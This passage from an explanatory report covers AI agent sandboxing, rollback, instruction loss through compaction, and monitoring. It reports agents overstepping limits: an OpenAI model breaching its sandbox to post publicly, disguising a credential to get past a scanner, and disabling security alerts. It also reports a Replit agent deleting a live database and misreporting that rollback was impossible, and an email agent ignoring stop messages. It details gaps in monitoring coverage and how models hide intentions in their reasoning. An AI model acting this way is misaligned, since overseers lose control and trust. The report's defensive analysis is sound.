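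Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry should be understood as granting capabilities, because allowing the address had also allowed every function available there, including file uploads to any customer's account. The filter now accepts a request to that service only if it carries that virtual machine's temporary token. Anthropic's engineers report that the established sandboxing software held up in all three products, while software they had built around it, such as this filter, failed.

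If the shop's developer allows GitHub so that the agent can download a package, the agent may also be able to publish the shop's code there. AISI's agents used the same site in July to leave messages for one another. Anthropic's documentation warns that allowing broad domains such as github.com can let data out. It adds that code in the sandbox may be able to use an approved domain name to reach a site that isn't on the list, because the standard filter doesn't inspect encrypted traffic.

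Companies can give an agent access to less than a whole site. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent sends code changes to GitHub through a separate program, which adds the real credential only after checking that the changes are going to the branch (line of development) the user chose. The agent can deliver its work without holding the user's GitHub password or writing to other branches.

For its own staff, OpenAI (2026) automatically allows access to its own domains and Microsoft's login page, bans a public text-sharing site and requires approval for unfamiliar addresses. Anthropic's reasoning implies that even allowing OpenAI's own domains grants broad access, because it covers every service OpenAI runs under them. NVIDIA similarly recommends narrow allowlists, with approval for everything else and bans that individual users cannot override. Narrow lists take more work to maintain,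 and every missing entry causes another prompt or a failed command.

### Files that other programs run later

A sandbox limits a program while it runs, but the files the program writes may remain after it stops. OpenAI's documentation warns about scripts, build steps and shell startup files, which other tools or the user may later run outside the sandbox, with access that the agent never had.

For example, a project that uses Git, the most widely used version-control program, can contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically when a developer saves a change or does certain other things. An agent confined to the project folder could write a hook there, and the developer's own copy of Git would run it later. *Workspace trust*, documentation from the container software company Docker, advises developers to review an agent's files as they would a contribution from an untrusted stranger.

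Both AI companies protect some of these files. Codex makes Git's data and its own settings read-only, even inside folders the agent can write to. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that an agent with write access to Claude Code's settings could leave behind commands or permission rules that take effect outside the sandbox at the next launch. It advises users to block those files and to check what an unattended run has left in other writable places.

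Malicious files can also arrive with a project. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a stranger's project could make it run commands before the user had agreed to anything. Three of the security reports that Anthropic received between mid-2025 and January 2026 involved code that ran before the user consented. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before processing those settings.

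Blocking special files cannot solve the whole problem, because the agent's main product is usually a program that someone intends to run. Even if the agent in the shop repairs the order program inside a perfect sandbox, the shop's server will run the repaired version the next morning with access to the real orders and the mail password, so a person or an automated check still has to review the code before then.

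### What isolation hides

Many companies install security software on staff computers to watch for suspicious activity. Some companies that considered Cowork asked why this software couldn't monitor what the agent was doing. The virtual machine that confines the agent also keeps the security software out, so the whole virtual machine appears to that software as a single running program.

Anthropic lets administrators export a log of events afterwards, but says this is no substitute for live monitoring. A log can help them work out what happened to a deleted folder, but it won't prevent the deletion. A company whose policy requires it to monitor every program on its computers may find a well-isolated agent harder to approve than a less isolated one.

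OpenAI's security staff use alerts from ordinary security software to see when Codex has done something unusual, but they also use Codex's own logs to help find out why. These logs can record the user's request, approval decisions, command results and blocked connections. They are most useful if the agent cannot edit them, so the harness should store them outside the folders where the agent can write.

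### Repairing a failing test

In the shop, the developer can use all this to give an agent a smaller job than "find out why the program crashes". Suppose the developer has written a test that gives the order program an invented order with no postcode and checks that the program stores it. The test fails, and the agent must repair the program. The developer could set these permissions, following least privilege:

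| | The agent may | What the refusal prevents | What the refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | Read the code, the tests and the tools needed to run them, but not the live settings or the rest of the computer | The agent cannot leak the mail password or the developer's private files | It cannot find a fault in the live settings |
| Writing files | Change the program and a temporary folder, but not the tests, Git's files or any settings | It cannot pass by weakening the test, or leave a hook for Git to run later | It cannot correct a faulty test or record its change in Git |
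| Network | Connect to nothing; a setup step installs the listed packages beforehand | It cannot e-mail customers, send code away or download a stranger's program | It cannot look up an error message or add a package |
| Credentials | Use a temporary database of invented orders, with no real passwords | It cannot change real orders, even if it runs the whole program | It may miss a fault that appears only with real addresses |
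| Commands | Run anything inside the sandbox, but nothing outside it | A mistaken command cannot reach the rest of the computer | Tests that need other programs on the computer will fail |

The last row doesn't limit the agent to a short list of commands, because one would add little here. OpenAI advises developers who write exceptions to the sandbox to allow a precise command such as "run the tests" rather than all of Python. That is safer than a broad rule, but "run the tests" is as open-ended as "run the program", so the developer should allow it only inside the sandbox.

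The agent runs the test, finds that line 88 fails on the empty postcode and changes two lines. The test now passes, but an older test fails because it needs a newer version of the spreadsheet package. The agent cannot download the package, so it stops and asks the developer. This is the agent's only question during the run, and the developer can answer it without interpreting a shell command. The developer checks the package and installs it through the setup step, so the agent stays offline. The developer then reads the two changed lines, runs the tests again and commits the change to Git.

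Of the seven changes in the original 60-command run, these permissions prevent the duplicate orders, the new log settings, the e-mails and the note for later sessions. They require the agent to ask before installing the package, and they allow the code edits, which the developer wanted. They don't prevent the agent from deleting the temporary files. The developer could forbid deletion, as Cowork's users can, but then the agent couldn't delete old results before rerunning the tests.

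## Engineering work on undoing an agent's actions

The permissions for the failing test would still let the agent delete the temporary files. The developer can accept that if the files can be recovered. A wrong answer from a text-only system needs no such preparation, because the developer can ignore it. Once an agent has done damage, somebody has to restore the earlier state, offset the damage with further actions or accept it. Resampling, which means asking the model again for a step, can replace a bad command only before it runs.

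*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early design for such recovery, argues that people should check an agent's results more and its proposed actions less, because code is hard to understand before it runs and the outcome is often much easier to judge. In the shop, a developer who approves "run the program" has to predict what it will do, but one who looks at the database afterwards can see the duplicate orders. The paper concedes that for some work, such as an audit report, the process may matter more.

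This makes sense only if the developer can undo a bad result. When that isn't possible, Patil and colleagues suggest limiting the possible damage in advance, for example by letting an agent read emails but not send them.

### Saving files and running programs

A file snapshot records how a set of files looked at one moment. The simplest way to make one is to copy the whole folder. Many systems instead use copy-on-write, which leaves the existing data unchanged and stores later changes separately. To go back, the system discards those changes. Copy-on-write suits agents because they usually change very little at a time. In the coding runs analyzed in *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), a step changed on average about 0.005% of the file data and 12% of the memory that running programs used.

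Restoring the files does not restore the programs that were using them. If the shop's order program has already loaded the edited settings into memory, it will keep using them after the developer restores the old settings file. A virtual-machine checkpoint saves the contents of memory along with the files, so programs can continue from where they were. The system must save both at the same moment, or the restored files may not match what the restored programs have in memory.

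Dong and colleagues compare several methods. E2B in this table is a commercial sandbox for agents, and DeltaBox is their own system:

| Method | What it saves | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the whole folder | Files | 0.1–10 seconds | 0.1–10 seconds |
| Snapshot by the file system | Files | 0.01–0.1 seconds | 0.01–1 second |
| Basic virtual-machine snapshot | Memory | 0.2–2 seconds | 0.1–0.7 seconds |
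| E2B's virtual machine | Files and memory | 1.1 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| DeltaBox | Files and memory | 0.011 seconds | 0.002 seconds |

DeltaBox is for agents that search by trying many routes and constantly backtracking. In Dong and colleagues' tests, these agents restored a checkpoint about as often as they saved one. Saving and restoring took over 40% of the running time with E2B, compared with 1–2% with DeltaBox.

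An agent doing an ordinary task returns to an earlier state much less often. *ToolSched* (2026) describes a system that uses checkpoints to recover when agents overload a shared computer. It saved a checkpoint before each of 1,946 commands and restored one only nine times. Saving slowed a command by 54 milliseconds on average, although the slowest checkpoint took 30 seconds. Time is therefore a weak reason to skip checkpoints, but storage can be a better one. The average checkpoint was about 600 megabytes, so keeping one for every command in a 200-command run would use about 120 gigabytes.

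Restoring a snapshot also leaves in place anything the agent stored outside it, such as notes in a separate long-term memory. In the July 2026 breakout from OpenAI's test environment, agents resumed messaging on a rebuilt server.

### Transactions and sagas

Databases have had a form of undo for decades called a transaction, which is a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. If the shop's program had stored all 40 orders in one transaction instead of one by one, the database would have dropped the first 11 when the program crashed. The agent's first test run would have left nothing behind either, and its last run would have stored each order once.

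Patil and colleagues use database transactions to let the user inspect an agent's changes before the database makes them permanent or cancels them. However, other people may have to wait for the same data while the user decides.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) addressed this problem for databases in *Sagas*. Transactions that run for a long time delay the shorter, more common ones. A saga splits a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, each of which takes effect as soon as it finishes, so other transactions don't have to wait for the whole sequence. The programmer also supplies compensating transactions. If the saga fails partway through, the database runs these to amend what the finished steps have done, normally starting with the latest.

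*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that has to reserve a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then send a confirmation. Suppose the flight booking fails after the agent has reserved the hotel and the car. The agent cancels the car and then the hotel, but the hotel charges a cancellation fee. Other travelers may by then have seen the hotel as full and gone elsewhere. The compensating actions produce an acceptable result but don't restore the original situation.

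They can still be better than a snapshot when other people use the same system. If the shop's developer notices the duplicate orders a day later, restoring yesterday's database would remove them, along with every order customers have placed since. Deleting the 22 extra entries would keep the new orders, but the developer has to know which entries are extra, and the warehouse may already have packed some of those orders. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over time, notes that compensation assumes that a suitable compensating action exists and that someone can reconstruct the earlier state.

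### Sorting commands by how well they can be undone

A reversible action is one after which the system can return to exactly its earlier state. After a compensable action, a new action can offset the effect but not erase it. After an irreversible action, nothing the developer does can take the effect back. Some shell commands of each kind are:

| Class | Command | What the developer can do afterwards |
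|---|---|---|
| Reversible | `sed -i` changes a line in the program | Restore the file from the snapshot |
| Reversible | `rm -r tmp` deletes a temporary folder | Restore the folder, if the snapshot includes it |
| Compensable | `git push` sends a code change to a repository that colleagues share | Send a second change that reverses it, though colleagues may have used the first |
| Compensable | `psql -f orders.sql` adds orders to the live database | Delete the added orders, though someone may have acted on them |
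| Irreversible | `mail` sends a message to a customer | Send a correction, which the customer reads after the original |
| Irreversible | `curl -T settings.ini` uploads the settings file to a stranger's site | Change the password in the file, but the stranger keeps everything else |

Whether a command can be undone often depends on what someone did before it ran. Without a snapshot, `rm -r tmp` is irreversible, and so is some routine work on code and databases. Rewriting a project's Git history can permanently destroy work that is no longer on any branch, and removing a column from a database table destroys the values in it.

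A command's name may also be a poor guide to whether its effects can be undone. In the shop, "run the program" had a compensable effect (the added orders) and an irreversible one (the e-mails). A harness that sorts commands by name would have to treat this one as irreversible every time or sometimes misclassify it.

### Who writes the undo action

GoEX can prompt the model for a way to reverse an action. For a call to an outside service, the model generates both the action and its reversal, and the system records whether the reversal worked for next time. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong once for each new kind of call. For files and databases, GoEX can first try the action and its reversal in a container. Developers who need a guarantee can supply their own pairs of actions and reversals and restrict the model to those.

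Other designs also rely on models to plan the recovery. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM generates compensating actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order if something fails. Another system, STRATUS, has a separate undo agent with a list of everything the other agents have done. The weakness of these designs is that a model that has misunderstood an action may also misunderstand how to reverse it.

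Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, leave less to the model. Their system covers both the agent's sandbox and a database outside it:

1. The agent's database requests go through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the database.
2. Before a request changes anything, the proxy saves the old values. It also records which entries the request adds.
3. If the proxy cannot make a request undoable, it rejects the request before it runs.
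4. To go back, the system reverses the database changes, starting with the latest, and restores the files and running programs in the sandbox.

Planarian added about 1% to the running time of system-administration tasks and 3% to database tasks. Guo and colleagues measured this by replaying recorded runs, so the figures show how much the ability to undo slows tasks down, not how often people could repair real damage. The prototype proxy handles only one kind of database request, and it relies on nobody else changing the same data. The shop's live database, where customers place orders all day, would not meet that condition.

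### Agents that go back by themselves

An agent can also use a checkpoint to improve its own work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the project folder and the model's prompt each time the model makes a decision. If the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a short account of what it has learned. The system restores the folder and prompt, adds this account and lets the agent try again.

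Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The agent completed 62% of the tasks when it could only carry on from where it was, and 88% when it could go back. They also gave the agent another chance at 50 failed runs, starting from the same point. It rescued 8% by carrying on and 30% by going back.

In one task, an agent had to repair a program and leave six deliberately damaged image files unchanged. It repaired the program but then ran a command with the wrong setting, which replaced the damaged files with valid ones. An agent that could only continue from that point made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning each time got the originals back but lost its repairs, and it didn't finish in 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before the bad command,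 kept its repairs and finished the task.

Restoring the files mattered most. When the system restored the prompt but left the files changed, the agent completed 44% of the tasks, fewer than when it could not go back. The changes from the abandoned attempt were still in the folder, but the restored prompt did not include them. When the system restored the files but not the prompt, the agent completed 66%, slightly more than when it could not go back.

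These results probably overstate how well agents would recover in ordinary work. Each time the agent submitted its work, an automatic checker reported the first requirement it had not met. Most real projects have no such checker, so an agent may not notice that anything is wrong. AgentRewind also does not undo anything outside the project folder, such as data the agent has sent over the network.

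### Holding back what cannot be undone

Mohammadi and colleagues deal with irreversible actions by delaying them. In the travel example, Atomix makes the reservations at once, because it can cancel them, but queues the confirmation e-mail and notifies the agent that the e-mail is queued. Atomix sends the e-mail only when the whole booking is ready to be finalized. If the flight booking fails, Atomix deletes the e-mail and cancels the reservations.

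In simulated customer-service tests where each action had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks (57%) with no leftover damage. Returning to a checkpoint and replaying the work did about as well, finishing 16 (53%), while six other methods, including compensation on its own, finished at most 7%. The queue made more difference in a separate test of irreversible e-mails, where Atomix stopped all 500 that should not have gone out and sent all 500 that should.

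That second result depends on someone having correctly labeled e-mail as irreversible, and on every e-mail going through Atomix. An agent with a shell can easily break the second condition accidentally, for example by running the shop's order program, which contacts the mail server itself. To prevent this, the developer would have to block all other outbound traffic from the sandbox, so that the queue is the only route to the mail server.

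A queue also causes a problem when the agent needs a reply. An agent that asks a supplier for a price can't get an answer until the question has left the queue, and then the question can't be withdrawn. *Cordon* (2026) describes a similar system that guarantees full rollback only for local data. The system also holds outside effects back until a check has passed, but once they are released, it can only record them or try to compensate for them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems and concludes that none removes the need to deal with effects that have already reached an outside service.

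### A harmful change at step 33

Suppose an agent is updating the shop's price list, and the harness saves a checkpoint after every 10 steps. At step 33 the agent overwrites the prices with wrong ones. At step 34 it e-mails the new list to a regular customer. At step 37 a test fails and the developer discovers the mistake.

The last good checkpoint is from step 30, and restoring it discards steps 31 to 37. Steps 31 and 32 were fine, and some of the work after step 33 may have been too. The e-mail sent in step 34 can't be recalled, so the developer still has to write to the customer.

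In general, let h be the harmful step, d the number of steps until someone discovers it, and c the last checkpoint before the harm. Restoring c discards h + d − c steps, which here is 33 + 4 − 30 = 7. If the harness saves a checkpoint every k steps and the harm is equally likely to come at any point between two checkpoints, the average loss is (k + 1)/2 + d:

| Checkpoint interval | Average loss if discovery takes 4 steps | Average loss if discovery takes 40 steps |
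|---|---|---|
| Every step | 5 steps | 41 steps |
| Every 10 steps | 9.5 steps | 45.5 steps |
| Every 50 steps | 29.5 steps | 65.5 steps |

More frequent checkpoints help a lot when the developer discovers a mistake quickly. When discovery is slow, most of the loss comes from the delay, so saving at every step instead of every tenth makes little difference. The harness also has to keep old checkpoints for longer when discovery is slow. If the developer discovers the wrong prices at step 73, the checkpoints from steps 40, 50, 60 and 70 all contain them, and a harness that has kept only the latest three has nothing useful to restore.

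The checkpoint interval doesn't affect how many messages get out. If one step in 20 sends something to an outsider, an average of 0.2 messages go out in the four steps after the harm, and an average of two in 40 steps. The developer can reduce that number by discovering the harm sooner or by holding messages back. For example, if the harness released messages only every tenth step, the e-mail from step 34 would still have been waiting at step 37, and the developer could have deleted it. It would have gone out at step 40 if nobody had noticed the wrong prices by then.

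Restoring an earlier state can also cause new harm. The restored agent starts again from step 30 with no record of the e-mail, so it may send the customer a second one. *ACRFence* (2026) describes the same problem with a bank transfer. A bank can normally recognize a repeated request by its reference number, but after a restore the model may write a different number, and the bank then pays again. None of the 12 agent frameworks that *ACRFence* surveyed guaranteed that such an action would happen only once. The paper proposes a log of irreversible actions that survives the restore, so that the harness can give the agent the recorded result of the first transfer instead of making another. Someone still has to identify in advance which actions belong in the log.

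### The Replit database

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when no changes are allowed. After the deletion, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible.

The agent was wrong about that. LatestLY quotes Lemkin as posting, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) reports instead that he recovered the data manually, but in both accounts he got it back. The systems engineer Jack Vanlightly points out that Lemkin did so by ignoring the agent's advice.

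He could have learned the same thing from Replit's documentation. The Stack quotes a passage explaining that a rollback returns an app, including its database, to an earlier checkpoint. A rollback also discards everything that people or the agent have done since. A user who trusted the agent's answer might have given up on data that was still recoverable. The decision to try a restore should therefore not depend on what the agent says is possible, and the owner of a live system should practice a restore before one is needed.

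Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune, the company improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. It also began separating the databases agents use during development from those that hold live data. That separation is probably the most useful of the three changes, because an agent that cannot reach the live data cannot delete it, so the owner does not have to restore it.

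## Observations of long-running agents in use

Replit separated its databases only after an agent had deleted one. Companies test agents before release to find such problems earlier, but tests designed for short runs can miss failures that appear only when an agent works for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes several of these failures.

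OpenAI built a general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods, and had recently announced that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A limited group inside the company then used the model under monitoring. The model did things that existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access, changed the model and its safeguards, and later restored limited access. OpenAI chose which failures to describe and evaluated its own fixes.

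### Looking for another way

In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better training method. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but under the contest's instructions, entrants submit on GitHub, which the sandbox blocked. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and posted its submission publicly.

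Earlier models had given up on the submission without finding a way out of the sandbox. They were easier to contain partly because they stopped sooner, so testing only those models would have made the sandbox look stronger than it was. The new model followed an ordinary document it had read instead of the person it was working for, although nobody had attacked the model.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-breaking entries cite it, including one by an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The disclosure seems to have done no harm and probably helped the contest. But if the method had been a trade secret, OpenAI could not have made it secret again. One company's agent had also influenced another's through a public website.

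In another case, the model found that other systems had solved its problem and that their solutions were private. It tried to get them from the computers that ran the evaluation. A scanner that looks for credentials blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential to get past it. The model told the user what it was doing. OpenAI uses this case to argue that a series of steps can lead to an outcome nobody would approve, even when each step looks acceptable on its own. The case only partly supports that argument, because a reviewer who understood the disguised command might well have objected to it alone.

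In both cases, the model tried to get around a barrier, so refusing an action can make the model's next steps riskier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, attributes this behavior to OpenAI having trained the model not to give up. That is plausible, and it makes the problem hard to remove, because OpenAI has to stop the model from trying many ways out of its sandbox while still having it try many ways to find a proof.

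OpenAI used the failures to write tests in which a model has a chance to repeat them, and tried to make the tests as long and varied as real runs. It reports that models which improved on these tests also behaved more safely in use, but gives no figures. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as runs grew longer, and that training them to remember better made them follow their instructions for longer.

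### Instructions that drop out of the run

A long-running agent can lose an instruction through compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the history of a run approaches that limit, the harness typically has a model summarize it, discards the original and continues from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that anything the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model in later steps.

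In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI lab, described asking an OpenClaw agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. This had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real one the agent started deleting emails. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, reports that she lost over 200. In her post, which Willison reproduces, Yue writes that the size of the inbox triggered compaction and that the agent lost her instruction in the process.

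The deletion is well supported, because Yue published a screenshot of it. She attributes it to compaction, which the screenshot doesn't prove. Compaction also can't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop. She sent three stop messages over about two minutes, all after the deletions had begun, and finally had to run to the computer to end it. She had relied on chat messages to the malfunctioning agent, but she needed a control that would end the program whatever the model did.

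Experiments make her explanation credible. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents rules that they reliably obeyed while the rules were in view, then compacted the history into a summary. Across seven models and 1,323 runs, violations rose from 0% to 30%. Agents never broke a rule that the summary kept, but broke 38% of those it omitted. If the figures cover the same runs, the summaries omitted the rule nearly four times in five. The effect was about eight times larger for a company's own policies than for general safety norms, which a model probably knows from training.

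Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied longer and more realistic work. In one set of tasks, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying, no internet and no wrapping of the original program. On average, about one of the three rules was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. If each summary had independently dropped a third of the remaining rules, only 2% would have remained after ten rounds. About a third remained, so a rule that gets into the first summary has a good chance of staying. Another model judged which rules were missing, and the agents did not necessarily break those rules.

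Earlier and more frequent compaction made little difference to task scores for the two large-context models that compacted often enough to compare. A company that measured only whether its agents finished the job could therefore miss the loss of instructions. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent that forgets what it was building can reread its own code, but a rule such as "don't touch the live database" may exist only in the conversation. In recorded sessions with real users, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

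Chen found that keeping the rules out of the summary and reinserting them word for word after each compaction brought violations back to 0%. This took only about 47 tokens, though Chen reports that it still fails in some conditions. Yue could have done something similar by saving her instruction to a file, but according to VelvetShark's *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, she gave it only in chat. Read-only access to the inbox would have been safer still, because the mail server would have rejected the deletions even if the agent had lost the instruction.

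### What the next session inherits

Files that carry useful instructions from one session to the next can also carry harmful ones. Anthropic lists several places where text can outlast a session: the product's memory, the project instructions file, shared folders, and the working folders of scheduled agents. If an outsider's instruction gets into any of these, the harness loads it again each time the agent starts. For example, the shop's agent wrote a project note at command 59. If it had copied in a line from a malicious forum page, the danger would have remained after the session closed, and the developer might have searched the next run for the cause without finding it.

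After the February test in which a colleague's credentials leaked, Anthropic staff posted the working prompt in Slack to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack, so staff added a distinctive string to the discussion that would help them notice if an agent picked the prompt up. Anthropic doesn't report that any agent did, so the incident shows how easily dangerous text can end up within an agent's reach, but not that it caused harm.

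In one case of deliberate misuse, saved text shaped an agent's later sessions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude kept structured notes on what it had found and done, which let the group resume work after an interruption and hand it from one operator to another.

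### A harmful project in harmless requests

GTG-1002 also shows that a single request may reveal little about the plan behind it. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. Their software then divided the campaign into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and no instance had the wider plan. In the experiments on spreading harm over many steps, the model usually divides the harmful work itself, but in this campaign people divided it, so even an honest model with good judgment could have helped them.

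Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main transitions, such as the move from looking for weaknesses to using them. At its peak, the campaign made several requests per second, too many for a person to read. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its claims.

A text-only system could have answered many of the same questions, but the group would have had to act on each answer itself, which would have made the pace impossible. However, the high volume of sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the campaign. The company then spent ten days working out how far it reached and banned accounts as it found them.

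The attribution, the share of work and the number of victims all come from Anthropic. The company can see only how its own models are used. If a group sent half its tasks to another provider, neither company would have the whole sequence.

### Watching the whole run

OpenAI responded to its own failures mainly with trajectory-level monitoring, which judges a run by its sequence of actions rather than by each action alone. The monitor follows the run as it develops and looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the run and decides whether to let it continue. Unlike Schneider's monitors, which apply fixed rules about the order of actions, this one judges their purpose, so it can catch behavior that nobody wrote a rule for but can also misjudge that behavior.

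OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards on. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before and that everything they missed was low severity. It doesn't say how many cases there were, how many actions the safeguards caught, or how often they interrupted harmless work. The replays were also inexact, because a model may not choose the same action twice and the company could not rebuild every environment perfectly. The cases were the kind of failure that had prompted the new safeguards, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new one.

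The monitor missed both of the following low-severity incidents. In one, the model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees. In the other, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on a machine. The harm was small because access controls kept the model out in the first case and, by luck, the command timed out before it ran in the second.

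OpenAI adds that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs. If *n* independent runs include no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A thousand clean runs would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about one in 330, assuming the monitor detected every failure.

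By October the company had a larger system, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out in layers:

1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. They pass on whatever they flag, and the system adds a random 5% of the rest.
2. A model reviews the agent's recent messages, reasoning and commands.
3. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reads back through the run, including the parts from before compaction.
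4. For sensitive work, the system compares the run with network logs before it decides whether to alert a person.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* adds that training runs of the most advanced models and OpenAI's internal Codex sessions skip the first layer. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent compacts its history. OpenAI is moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes.

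According to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, OpenAI replayed the July 2026 breakout from its test environment, and its monitoring system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first got out. In the real event, that would have been more than 30 hours before they broke into another company's systems. Diario TI notes that OpenAI ran this test itself and that nobody has published an independent check. Better evidence comes from a real case in September, when the monitors took no more than 15 minutes to detect a model reaching the internet from a supposedly isolated training environment, and a person began to look at it three minutes later.

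### The price of reading everything

It is impractical for most users to read whole runs by hand. On two of the benchmarks that Salle and colleagues used, a single run produces several hundred thousand tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need 20 hours to read 400,000 tokens. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI called it impractical for a person to review even 10,000 lines of complex code.

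A model reads much faster, but rereading adds up. Suppose a run has 200 steps of 1,000 tokens each, and the monitor reads everything so far at each check:

| When the monitor reads the run | Tokens it reads in total | Most steps that can follow a harmful one before the check |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 20.1 million | 0 |
| After every 20 steps | 1.1 million | 19 |
| Once, at the end | 0.2 million | 199 |

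Checking at every step requires about 100 times as much reading as checking once at the end. A monitor can reduce this work by reusing earlier computation or keeping its own summary, but that summary can omit a rule, just as an agent's can. OpenAI also compromises by using layers, running checks that need little compute on most activity and more intensive checks on a small part of it. The total is evidently still large, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an August interview quoted by Mowshowitz that the company had moved "a lot of compute" to its new monitoring systems.

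Privacy also limits monitoring. To judge the shop's agent by its whole run, a monitor would have to read the customers' addresses and the mail password along with the commands. If the provider stores the run for later investigation, it keeps another copy of both. An employer can tell its staff that it reviews their sessions, but the shop's customers never agreed to such a review. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that when the company reuses real conversations to compare models, it first removes identifying details. This protects people but can hide facts a reviewer needs, such as whether an agent sent an invoice to the right customer.

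### What a reviewer still cannot see

A monitor can also miss a violation because the user's instruction is no longer in the context it reads. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's reviewing model works from the same context the agent had when it acted. If compaction has removed "don't delete anything until I tell you", the agent may appear to the reviewer to be tidying an inbox, as the user apparently wanted. The investigating agent could find the instruction in the full history, but it starts work only after the reviewer has objected. The harness could avoid this by giving the reviewer every message from the user, separately from the agent's summary.

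Anthropic warns that once a malicious tool result has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before they reach the model, although this slows the agent down and can still miss malicious ones.

Much of OpenAI's monitoring also depends on the model's written reasoning. The model that disguised a credential explained itself in its reasoning, which made its actions easy to understand afterwards. But OpenAI found in 2025 that if developers penalize a model for expressing bad intentions in its reasoning, it mostly continues to misbehave and learns to hide those intentions. A company that penalized a model for triggering its monitor could therefore get fewer alarms without changing the model's behavior.

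Other runs never reach a reviewer. Outside testers found that about 10% of the internal Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor between May and July 2026 may have gone unreviewed, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). Anthropic reviewed only 0.2% of some of its traffic. At that rate, a failure that occurs in ten runs has about a 2% chance of appearing in the sample. Except for its most advanced training runs, OpenAI's alerts reached people only during working hours, and its alerts for internal Codex traffic were switched off. An agent working overnight could therefore continue for hours after the monitor flagged it.

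Agents can also interfere with monitoring without meaning to avoid it. OpenAI describes an agent that had been told by its user not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include the security system's notifications and disabled them.

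## The July 2026 breakout from OpenAI's test environment

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two detailed reports on the case appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report gives a timeline of the events and describes the company's plans. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents wrote and did, mostly between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations.

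### One shared package server

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container with a shell. Many tasks allowed no direct internet access, but agents often have to install software, so OpenAI let the containers reach a package server. This server downloaded packages from the internet and kept copies for the agents. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated".

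The agents needed packages from outside the test environment, so the assumption that the environment was self-sufficient had failed before any of them misbehaved. Supplying the packages through one controlled service was a reasonable compromise, and it gave the agents much less access than opening the whole network would have. But all the agents used the same server, many with the same login, even though OpenAI wanted to keep them apart. The server also had the internet connection that the agents lacked.

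### The first note and the first way out

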